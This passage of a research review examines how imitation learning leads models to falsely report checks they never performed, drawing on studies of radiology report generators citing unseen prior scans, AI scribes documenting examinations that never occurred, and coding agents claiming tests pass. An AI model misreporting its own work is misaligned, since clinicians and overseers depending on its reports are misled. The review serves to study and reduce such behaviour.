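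Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning could teach it when. Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that what the model learns about when to do so depends on how its answers are scored. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When declining lost nothing, it increasingly declined. This makes sense, because a random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average, which is better than losing 3 but worse than losing none.

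Kang and colleagues also found the same problem in scoring models. A scorer whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, right or wrong. If a scorer learned to give high scores to claims about tests in this way, reinforcement learning could reward false reports because of a flaw in the scorer's own training examples. It would then be even harder to tell whether imitation or reward had caused the false reports. In an experiment with short biographies, they built a scorer that gave lower scores to unfamiliar claims. Training with it produced biographies in which 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% for an ordinary scorer and 47% for imitation alone.

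### Does learning new facts teach a model to make things up?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a better-known test of the same conjecture. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, factual questions many times each, with different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

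The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and it got worse as it learned them. With half the facts unknown, its accuracy on the test questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With only unknown facts, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Much of this loss was on facts the model had already known well. In the run with only unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on unknown facts about some kinds of subject also hurt answers about other kinds, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model was learning to answer without a basis.

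Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" stopped the decline. At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong before.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies in which unknown facts also increased hallucination in longer texts and in general instruction data. The effect therefore seems real, but the explanation for it has held up less well. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and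 others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

Accuracy on facts the model had known fell by 39 points with a million blended names, but by no more than 4 with codes, however many facts the model learned. If the model were simply learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of names should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things, so learning about Bergadena can damage what the model knows about Milan. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy's outputs cut the original 15-point drop to about 2 points.

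This removes much of the support that the 2024 result seemed to give the imitation hypothesis. It doesn't weaken the support from the experiments by Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues looked only at questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. A false report of a check is more like a question the model never had the answer to. For those questions, the evidence that models copy the typical training answer still looks fairly good, though it comes from short answers and a small, old model.

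### A teacher with the solution in view

Researchers recently created something close to the box problem by accident. In a popular way of training models on mathematics, one copy of a model sees a worked solution and acts as the teacher, while another copy sees only the question and learns to imitate the teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard training loss, the student can at best match the teacher's average behavior over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. Where the teacher's words depend on a solution the student can't see, some error remains that updating the student alone can't remove.

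Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve problems with and without a correct solution in the prompt. They collected 800 correct answers of each kind and fine-tuned the model separately on each set. The original model scored 54.8% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its score fell to 51.0% after training on the answers written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on those written with it.

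In a sample of 100 problems, the unaided answers each used words like "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times, while the answers written with the full solution in view used them about nine times. A writer who has the solution has little need to look for mistakes, and the model that learned to copy these answers apparently lost some of its ability to find its own mistakes. In the training set, the answers written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, so the model may have done worse partly because it learned to write less. In either case, the experiment is about missing checks and doesn't show a model claiming to have made checks it skipped.

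In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found students that came closer to making a false report. The students saw only the questions at test time, but wrote phrases such as "the given solution", as if they had one. They scored between 56% and 63%, depending on what the teacher had seen, against 66% for the model without this training. In a related experiment, the teacher was given an outline of the solution and continued the students' attempts for a few words at the points where teacher and student disagreed most. It referred openly to its outline 507 times and gave recognizable signs of a correction 64 times. In one continuation it wrote "checking the private reasoning DAG", using the outline's name. The teacher had an outline it could consult, but a student that learned to write the same words would be reporting a check it could not make.

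Students don't always learn to mention information that only the teacher had. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured how often students did this on a test for agents that use tools, and found no increase as training went on.

### When the hidden fact shows

The box problem disappears if the boxes have glass lids, because the imitator can then see the prize and copy the expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues note that real observations often contain enough information to reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues add that when the world's responses soon reveal it, it hardly matters that the imitator mistakenly treats its own actions as evidence. The error is large when the expert's behavior is perfectly regular and the world's responses are noisy. Test reports look like a bad case on both counts, because a careful expert writes "tests pass" only when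 it is true, and a model that writes it falsely often gets no response that contradicts it.

A capable model might still judge from the code alone that a patch works, as an experienced programmer can. Its claims about the patch could then be accurate, but its reports of test runs would not be. The closest real case to the boxes is probably chest X-ray reporting, where models trained on radiologists' reports have mentioned earlier scans they were never given.

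A model with a terminal can run the tests instead of guessing. But *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* suggests why access to a tool may not be enough. If people are good at mental arithmetic and rarely use a calculator, a model that imitates them will rarely use one either, even if its own arithmetic is poor. Similarly, a programmer may skip the tests because she knows her change can't affect them, and a model may copy how often she skips them without knowing what she knows.

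The model also has to learn what to write when the tests fail. If the model in the invented example had a terminal and tested every patch, 40 of 100 would fail, and the experts' finished work contains almost no examples of how to report a failure.

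## Chest X-ray reports that mention scans the model never saw

Hospital patients often have several chest X-rays within a few days, and the radiologist who reads the latest one needs to know what has changed. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose doctors had drained fluid from around his right lung. His report describes air around that lung as "new from prior exam". Drainage can let air in, so the new air may be a complication of the procedure. The radiologist had to look at the earlier scan or its report to know that the air was new.

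Radiology reports routinely compare a scan with an earlier one. MIMIC-CXR, the public collection behind much of this research, holds 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*). From those counts, 71% of the examinations followed an earlier one of the same patient. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022, *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*) searched the reports for 18 words that radiologists use in comparisons, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "worse", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. That figure somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because the search also catches phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

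A typical report generator learns to predict each word of the radiologist's report from the current image and the words before it. It doesn't get the earlier scan, although the radiologist's wording depended on that scan, much as the expert's choice of box depended on the prize. At best, the model can learn how often radiologists write "unchanged" about images like this one. For example, a patient whose X-ray shows many tubes has probably been in the hospital for a while, so "unchanged" is a good guess.

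### Deleting the sentences and training again

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, tested the effect of removing the comparisons from the training reports. Their model, RadTex, combines a network that reads images with one that writes text. It is very small by current standards, with about 360 million parameters. It learned entirely by predicting words people wrote, first in captions of ordinary photographs and then in MIMIC-CXR reports.

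A pattern search found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of the reports the model generated. Quigley and colleagues then deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" (which catches "compared" and "comparison") and restarted the training. The references fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in about one report in a thousand. A clinical score, which measures whether the generated report and the radiologist's report mention the same medical findings, fell by 4.0%.

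Part of that loss may come from deleting whole sentences. One sentence in a MIMIC-CXR report that Ramesh and colleagues reprint describes an increase in cloudiness since the last scan, consistent with pneumonia. Without that sentence, the training example no longer mentions the pneumonia. The deletions don't seem to have made the model worse at reading images. In a separate comparison, a classifier built on its image network scored 79.3% with the sentences removed and 78.7% with them present, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

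The best way to separate imitation from the other explanations would be to train two copies of a model on examples that differ only in whether they mention unseen checks, and this comparison is very close to that. Neither version of RadTex went through reinforcement learning, so no scorer could have rewarded it for sounding thorough. Neither had an earlier scan to misread or a record of a comparison to lose track of. The model stopped producing the sentences when they were removed from its training examples, so it had been writing them because radiologists did.

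This result was almost guaranteed, since a model trained on reports that never use "compared" will hardly ever write the word. It is still consistent with imitation as the explanation, because ordinary next-word prediction is enough to produce false reports of a check, without a motive to deceive.

### What the pattern search missed

Quigley and colleagues used the same search to delete sentences and to count what remained, so the 99.8% covers only the wording they searched for. Ramesh and colleagues found "unchanged" in 28.5% of MIMIC-CXR reports, "prior" in 24.8% and "stable" in 19.0%. A sentence with "unchanged" or "stable" stayed in the training data unless it also contained "prior" or "compar".

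The cleaned model kept using these words. Quigley and colleagues print four reports that it wrote from an image alone, and all four contain a comparison. In one, the outline of the heart is "stable", although the model had seen only one scan. In another, fluid in the lungs "has worsened and has not decreased" and a catheter "has been removed". Four reports are too few to estimate the rate of false comparisons after cleaning, but it was probably far above one in a thousand. If anything, this supports the imitation hypothesis, because the model kept producing phrases that remained in its training data.

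Longer word lists tend to overcount references to earlier scans. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, searched 165 generated reports for 43 fragments, including "more", "new" and "develop". Their counts matched those of radiology experts in 135 reports, were too high in 22 and were too low in eight.

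### Silencing the comparison

Ramesh and colleagues had already tried a gentler edit than deleting whole sentences. They estimated that rewriting all of MIMIC-CXR with GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would cost $92,000, or $16,560 if a small classifier first picked out the sentences that needed rewriting. They chose a cheaper model that deletes individual words, and its edits were also closer to those made by hand. It cut the number of comparison words in the reports by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

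The deletions left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." An editor who has only the text also can't turn "Heart size is stable" into a description of the current image, because the sentence doesn't indicate whether the heart is normal or enlarged. Ramesh and colleagues retrained a system that assembles reports from existing ones and tested it against reports that a radiologist and two medical students had edited. Its scores rose slightly, with the best result on one measure of similarity in meaning going from 0.229 to 0.235.

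Banerjee and colleagues instead trained a finished report generator to prefer reports without comparisons. They took 19,806 reports, had GPT-4 remove the references to earlier exams, and used each original and its edited version as a pair. Their method, direct preference optimization, lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

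where $x$ is the X-ray with any accompanying notes, $y_+$ is the edited report and $y_-$ the original. The model in training gives a report the probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before this training gives it $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the edited report more strongly than the frozen copy does. So the original serves as an example of what not to write, which ordinary imitation has no way to use.

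| Version of the model | Lines per report that mention earlier exams | Reports with at least one such line | Reports with a major error, as judged by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Imitation of the edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| Preference training, half weight on unaffected lines | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
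| Preference training, unaffected lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

The version with the fewest references also had the most major errors. The experts read only 33 reports from each version, so the difference between 64% and 85% is seven reports, but that is still a reason for caution.

Training the model to imitate the edited reports hardly helped, which seems to contradict the RadTex result. I don't think the experiment supports Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that better data alone can't remove these references, because the edited reports still contained some.

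GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and the paper estimates that roughly 1.17 lines per report still contained one. The model already wrote only 1.34 such lines per report, so the small drop to 1.28 is about what imitating these examples should have produced.

A model trained on reports without comparisons also can't make a valid comparison even when given the earlier scan, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. Their alternative doesn't change the model's training. They record its internal activity on pairs of reports with and without references to the past, extract the difference, and push the model away from it as it writes. In their main test, a classifier's average estimate that the text referred to the past fell from 0.237 to 0.189, while a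 score for clinical findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method worked less well on a model with a different design. A hospital could switch it off when an earlier scan is available, but a model trained only on single images would still be unable to compare two.

### Making the comparison possible

Kang, Lee and colleagues gave the model the missing material instead. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on single images and another with clinical context from the records. This context included the reason for the examination, other views of the chest and up to two earlier examinations with their reports. They then tested both versions on single images without any context, so neither had an earlier scan to compare with.

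In the findings section, which lists what the radiologist observes, comparison words appeared in 22.9% of reports from the first version and 10.7% from the second. In the impression, which gives the conclusions, they fell from 43.8% to 25.8%. The second version had still trained on reports full of comparisons, but many of those comparisons came with the earlier scan. As the imitation hypothesis predicts, the model could therefore learn, at least in part, to compare only when it had an earlier scan.

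The remaining rates are high. Some of the training reports probably still referred to scans the model didn't get, since Kang, Lee and colleagues included only the two most recent examinations and limited the number of images. Their list of 33 terms also contains words like "new" and "recent", which don't always signal a comparison.

This fix needs linked patient histories and more computation for each report, and one of the three models tested failed to train on impressions with the full context. But when MedGemma had the context in both training and use, its agreement with radiologists rose from 40.2 to 43.4 points out of 100 for findings and from 52.7 to 57.1 for impressions. Little of this gain came from the earlier examinations, which raised the score by 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 for impressions when added after all the other context.

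So the model may make little use of the earlier scan, or the score may barely reflect comparisons. A model given both scans can still write "unchanged" without comparing them. One test is to swap in a different earlier scan and see whether the sentence changes.

Telling the model that an earlier scan exists isn't enough. *CCD* (2025) describes clinical notes that mention earlier X-rays and a side view even though the model receives only one frontal image, and treats such notes as a possible source of hallucination.

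### Newer report generators

False comparisons remain common in recent research systems. Fan and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR to train a report generator that retrieves similar reports and predicts separately whether a report should mention a finding and whether the finding is present. They tested it on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. Two physicians found unsupported comparisons with the past in 9 of its reports, compared with 20 of the 22 from a baseline model. However, 20 of the new model's reports still contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement, as did all 22 of the baseline's. The sample is small, and Fan and colleagues couldn't confirm exactly which files the physicians had seen or that the review was blind.

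The usual way of scoring these systems, by word overlap with the radiologist's report, can hide the problem. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the new model wrote "Hilar contours are stable" about the area where blood vessels enter the lungs, and the radiologist had written almost the same. Only the radiologist had a basis for this comparison, but the model still gets credit for the matching words. For this reason, Banerjee and colleagues also scored their models against edited reports. Reinforcement learning with a word-overlap score would reward false comparisons.

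Models can copy reports of other actions too. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five models with radiologists in emergency care and found that one, MedVersa, invented a statement about communication with a physician. Radiologists contact the treating doctor about urgent findings and note it in the report, so this looks like the same kind of copying, though it is a single example.

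There is less evidence about general assistants. *HalluCXR* (2026) found hallucinations in about 71% of chest X-ray answers from each of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both. The figure comes from automatic keyword matching and covers every kind of hallucination, so it doesn't show how often the assistants invented an earlier scan.

### Notes of examinations that nobody performed

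AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes, also lack information that the doctor has. A doctor can listen to a patient's lungs or press on the abdomen without saying what she finds, so the microphone doesn't pick it up. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians asked for a tool that could capture the examination without their having to describe it aloud, which one physician found awkward. A scribe that has learned what notes usually contain could write that the examination was normal when the doctor hadn't described it.

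This does seem to happen with AI scribes. *Beyond human ears*, a review of their risks, reports that they have documented examinations that never occurred. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 47% of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of that group said the hallucinations were frequent. They included tests and measurements, such as blood pressure, that nobody had discussed.

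These figures don't give the share of notes with an invented examination, and there seems to be no good estimate. *Beyond human ears* cites overall hallucination rates of around 1–3% from some studies, but the definitions vary. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who checked randomly chosen notes of their own found hallucinations infrequent. But a doctor who reviews a note hours later may not remember whether she listened to the patient's lungs, so such reviews could miss invented examinations. The scribes' makers keep the details of the underlying models private, so it is hard to say whether imitation is the cause.

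### From a small model to a general assistant

RadTex shows that imitation alone can produce false reports of a check. It can't show how much imitation contributes in a general assistant, which differs in ways that could raise or lower the rate of such reports. RadTex always received one image, so nothing in its input distinguished a report with a sound comparison from one without. It also had no way to ask for the earlier scan. An assistant can detect that the user attached only one image, and it was trained on many texts in which people admit that they lack information. It has usually also gone through reinforcement learning, which may have penalized or rewarded invented comparisons.

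The MedGemma version trained with context is a better stand-in because it sometimes had an earlier scan and sometimes didn't. It partly learned to tell these cases apart, but it still used comparison words without a basis in 11% of findings and 26% of impressions.

Repeating the RadTex experiment on an assistant would also be much harder. Quigley and colleagues could delete sentences from every report used to train their model and start training over. A developer can remove unsupported claims about tests from a fine-tuning set, but the assistant has already been trained on similar claims, and the new examples would have to overcome the tendency it learned from them.

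## Number puzzles: training on the solution or on the search

A computer program that solves a number puzzle can record every step of its search, including the steps that failed, whereas a radiology report doesn't show everything the radiologist looked at. Researchers can therefore train one model on the puzzle solutions alone and another on the whole search.

A popular puzzle for this is Countdown, named after a television game show. The player has to reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a set of given numbers, and must use each of them exactly once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. A clean solution takes two steps:

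1. 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5.
2. 5 + 5 = 10, which is the target.

A program that tries the options in turn produces a longer record:

1. 2 × 5 = 10. This equals the target, but the 3 is still unused, so the program continues with 3 and 10.
2. 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7. Both miss, so it goes back to the start.
3. 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6.
4. 5 + 6 = 11 and 6 − 5 = 1. Both miss, so it goes back again.
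5. 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5.
6. 5 + 5 = 10, which is the target.

The clean solution doesn't show that 2 × 5 is a tempting start that doesn't lead to the target. It also leaves out four comparisons with the target that each showed an attempt had failed. A clean solution to a puzzle with four given numbers leaves out much more. The player can combine any of 6 pairs first, then any of 3, then the last 1, with a choice of four operations each time. That makes $24 \times 12 \times 4 = 1{,}152$ possible paths, the figure given in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025).

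### Training on dead ends

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training on 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles. One training set contained a direct, correct solution to every puzzle. The other contained records from 12 simple search programs, which explored the options in different orders and used rough rules to guess which were promising. Only about 57% of these records reached the target. In one example from the paper, the direct solution takes three steps, while the search record lists 30 intermediate positions before the final step.

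They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on each set, for the same number of training steps. On new puzzles, the model trained on solutions solved 25.7% and the model trained on searches solved 51.3%, although its training set contained about 215,000 fewer correct solutions. Part of this advantage probably comes from more tries, since the search model went through an average of about 75 positions in each puzzle it solved, while the other model wrote a single short path. But extra tries only help a model that can tell when an attempt has failed and go back.

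The search model then improved with further training. One version attempted the training puzzles again and trained on 100,000 of its own successful records, and after three rounds it solved 55.6% of new puzzles. Another used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches. It solved 56.5% and made 0.7 arithmetic errors per record, down from 2.2. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles that the search programs had failed on when they produced the training set, and about 4% of a harder sample that none of the 12 programs could solve.

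The clean solutions have the same flaw as the records of the expert who always opens the right box, because whoever wrote them already knew which first step would work. A model that doesn't know can make up for it in Countdown by searching, because the puzzle contains everything it needs, but a coding model without a terminal can't replace a missing test run by thinking longer.

Gandhi and colleagues measured puzzle-solving, so their results give little direct evidence about false reports, though the same setup could provide some. Every clean solution ends with the words "Goal Reached", but 43% of the search records never reach the goal. If the imitation hypothesis is right, the model trained only on successes should be more likely to write "Goal Reached" after missing the target. A program could easily count such cases, since the text gives the final number and the target side by side. The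 published error counts can't test this prediction, because they cover only the models trained on searches and have no category for false claims of success.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that people who notice a mistake while writing an article usually delete it. A language model's training data therefore rarely contains a mistake followed by its correction. The researchers tested whether training on more of these corrected mistakes would help.

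Ye and colleagues used computer-generated versions of school word problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has from a chain of facts about other quantities. Each line of a solution works out one quantity. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions at a chosen rate, each followed by a marker that means "go back". The models in the main comparison trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on solutions with mistakes had fewer problems in their training data.

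The table gives results for one version of the test, in which models trained on problems that need at most 15 operations had to solve problems that need 23.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mistakes | 77.7% |
| Mistakes at a rate of 5% | 83.9% |
| Mistakes at a rate of 20% | 91.6% |
| Mistakes at a rate of 50% | 93.6% |
| Mistakes at a rate of 50%, with the mistaken words left out of the loss | 94.8% |
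| No mistakes, then light fine-tuning with mistakes at 20% | about 63% to 79% |
| No mistakes, then full further training with mistakes at 20% | 88.3% |
| Fake mistakes at a rate of 20% | 91.0% |
| Fake mistakes at a rate of 50% | 61.1% |

Even when trained with a mistake rate of 20%, the model mostly wrote correct lines, because a correct line was still the most likely continuation at every point in its training data. It went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems.

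The model trained on solutions without mistakes often had some internal sign that it had made one. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity recognized the mistake about 60% of the time, right after the model began on a quantity it couldn't yet work out. But when Ye and colleagues used such a detector to make the model redo the faulty line, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Detecting mistakes and correcting them seem to be different skills, and finished solutions mainly teach detection. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added parameters, didn't teach correction either. A coding agent trained mostly on finished work might likewise have some internal sign that its patch is wrong and still not act on it, though backpack problems are very different from software.

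The result for fake mistakes is the most relevant to reports of checks. Ye and colleagues made fake mistakes by taking the beginning of a later line in the solution, inserting it early and marking it as a mistake. Some of these insertions weren't mistakes, because some lines can come in either order, so the training data showed a correction where there was nothing to correct. At a rate of 20%, this method worked almost as well as using real mistakes. Models trained this way also backtracked more often on new problems, presumably sometimes for no reason. So a training record can improve a model's accuracy even if some of its corrections are fictitious.

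### Published solutions and how people find them

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, make a general claim about published solutions. For routine algebra, they argue, a textbook solution follows roughly the steps that someone would take to find it. For hard problems it doesn't, and they describe the real process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \ldots \to z_K \to (s_1, \ldots, s_n, a)$$

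where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the steps of the published solution and $a$ is the answer. The $z$'s are the thoughts and attempts that the solution leaves out, which Xiang and colleagues call the Meta Chain-of-Thought. All of them come before $s_1$, so even the first published step can depend on how the whole search turned out.

Xiang and colleagues use the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad as their example. A line passes through one of several points on a plane, no three of which lie on a straight line. The line rotates clockwise around that point until it meets another, then rotates around the new point, and so on forever. Can one choose the start so that the line rotates around every point infinitely many times? The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge. It begins with a line that has about half the points on each side,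 and a reader can't see why until nearly the end. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, most of the others tried standard tools that led nowhere, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The solution is easy to find online, but there is hardly any discussion of why the standard tools fail.

They cite the length of answers to competition problems as evidence that this matters for models. Most models' answers were about as long as the human solutions at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 models, which write a reasoning trace first, matched that length on the easiest problems but wrote far more on harder ones. Their lead over other models also grew on the harder problems. This fits the idea that the o1 models had learned to write out the missing search, but length alone can't show what the extra text does.

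Leaving out the attempts makes a proof harder to learn from but no less trustworthy, because a reader can verify each line without knowing how anyone found it. A reader who is told "all tests pass" can't verify that from those words alone.

### Writing the missing thoughts

If the thoughts behind a text are missing, a developer can use a model to reconstruct them. Ruan and colleagues raised a small model's MATH score from 5.7% to 25.4% by training with reconstructed thoughts. The 5.7% came from a model trained on the same text about 16 times. As a stronger comparison, they also trained a model on new text throughout, and it scored 11.2%, still well below the model trained with thoughts.

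They then had the small model improve by writing thoughts itself. After some initial training on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, it proposed four candidate thoughts for each passage, and a program picked one at random with weights

$$w = \frac{p(z, x)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the passage, $z$ is a thought, $p$ is the probability the model gives to the two together and $q$ is its probability of proposing that thought after seeing the passage. The weights favor simple thoughts that make the passage easy to predict. The model trained on the chosen thoughts, and its performance improved for at least three rounds.

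In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large gains without trying to recover the author's thoughts. They asked a model to simulate an expert reading each document and added the resulting commentary after the text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the combined text scored 50.1% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Some of the gain may come from learning to imitate the model that wrote the commentary. But the commentary isn't presented as a record of what the author did, so there is less risk of giving a false history of the work.

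In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the work behind about 300,000 public code repositories. A model simulated a team of programming agents that planned each project, read files and wrote code, inventing the commands and their results. Zeng and colleagues warn that such records are prone to hallucination, so they replaced the invented file contents with the real ones. They also tried several versions of each thought and kept those that made the real code easier to predict.

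The gains were modest. A model trained partly on these histories scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, compared with 34.8% when the raw code replaced them. On a test of skills that coding agents need, the model scored 30.1% when the histories left out the refined thoughts, 29.7% when they included them, and 29.0% with the raw code.

### Checks that nobody made

The methods of Ruan and of Zeng both favor thoughts that make the finished text easy to predict, even if nobody had those thoughts. Suppose a model has to reconstruct the thoughts behind the sales-tax change and its description. The thought "I ran the suite and everything passed first time" makes "all tests pass" very easy to predict, so it would probably score well, even though the programmer's first run had two failures. It would score equally well if the programmer had never run the tests.

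Some prompts explicitly ask for reasoning that hides how it was produced. *Recon* (2026) gives a model a person's actual reply and asks for the thoughts that led to it, which "must read as if the response has not been written yet". *Beyond the Answer* (2026) has a model repair faulty reasoning so that it reaches a supplied answer. The prompt tells the model not to invent facts to justify the answer or mention that it was supplied.

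Showing a model the answer can also damage the reasoning it writes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only whether the model writing the training examples could see the answer. When it could, the model trained on those examples scored 16.2 percentage points lower on a set of mathematics problems. Most of the harm came from examples that stated the answer early instead of working it out. Instructing the writing model to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Hiding the answer avoided the loss, but the trained model scored 95.1%, no better than the original model's 95.2%.

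A filter that keeps only examples with correct answers would miss this problem, because the answers are correct. Accuracy can even rise while the written reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model trained on another model's reasoning. On questions the model answered correctly both before and after this training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22% to 38%, excluding steps judged uncertain.

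Zeng and colleagues left the results of commands out of the training loss, so the model practiced writing thoughts and commands but not results. That should make the model less likely to invent test output. However, the commands they describe can read and write files but can't run them. In the short example they print, the agents write a calculator program and declare the project complete without running it. The reconstruction was supposed to restore the debugging that finished code leaves out, but this example contains no debugging.

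A developer can avoid invented results by having an agent redo the work in a real environment, where the tests are actually run. Zeng and colleagues chose simulation because real environments can be expensive to run and take a lot of engineering to set up and maintain. A real environment would make the test results in the transcript true, but the transcript would still record the agent's checks and wouldn't show which checks the programmer had thought worth making.

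## Mathematics graded by the answer or by the step

A developer can also keep the training examples as they are and change what is scored. In mathematics, developers have scored the final answer, each written step, or the whole argument. The choice affects how much a reader can trust the working behind a correct answer.

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and writing 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong and would turn 16/62 into 1/2. A teacher who looks only at the answer gives her full marks. In reinforcement learning, a scorer that checks only the answer does the same, so training makes crossing out digits more likely, just as it would for dividing the top and bottom by 16. The method will lose marks on other fractions, so scoring answers does discourage bad working, but only where it leads to wrong answers.

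Language models can also reach a correct answer through a false step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the model is asked how many face masks someone uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

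### Wrong steps under right answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in several ways. One version imitated step-by-step solutions that people had written. Another wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those with the right final answer as training examples for the next round, without anyone judging the steps.

The two versions gave wrong final answers at almost the same rate, 22.3% of the test problems for the imitator and 23.5% for the answer-trained version. People then read solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly, and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the answer-trained version's.

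The relevant figure here is the number of wrong steps in solutions with right answers. Anyone with an answer key can reject a solution with a wrong answer, but the key doesn't help identify one that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Similarly, testing a patch may not reveal a false report of a check, because the patch can still work.

The researchers also trained scorers to choose among a model's 96 solutions. An answer-based scorer learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. A step-based scorer learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

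| Training of the model | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | Answer-based scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | Step-based scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
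| Reward for right answers | Answer-based scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the answer-based scorer | Answer-based scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

These error rates are noisy. Two people read each solution, and the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both have to agree on a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Under the same two rules, the imitator's 11.4% becomes 4.8% and 18.0%, so its error rate is lower either way.

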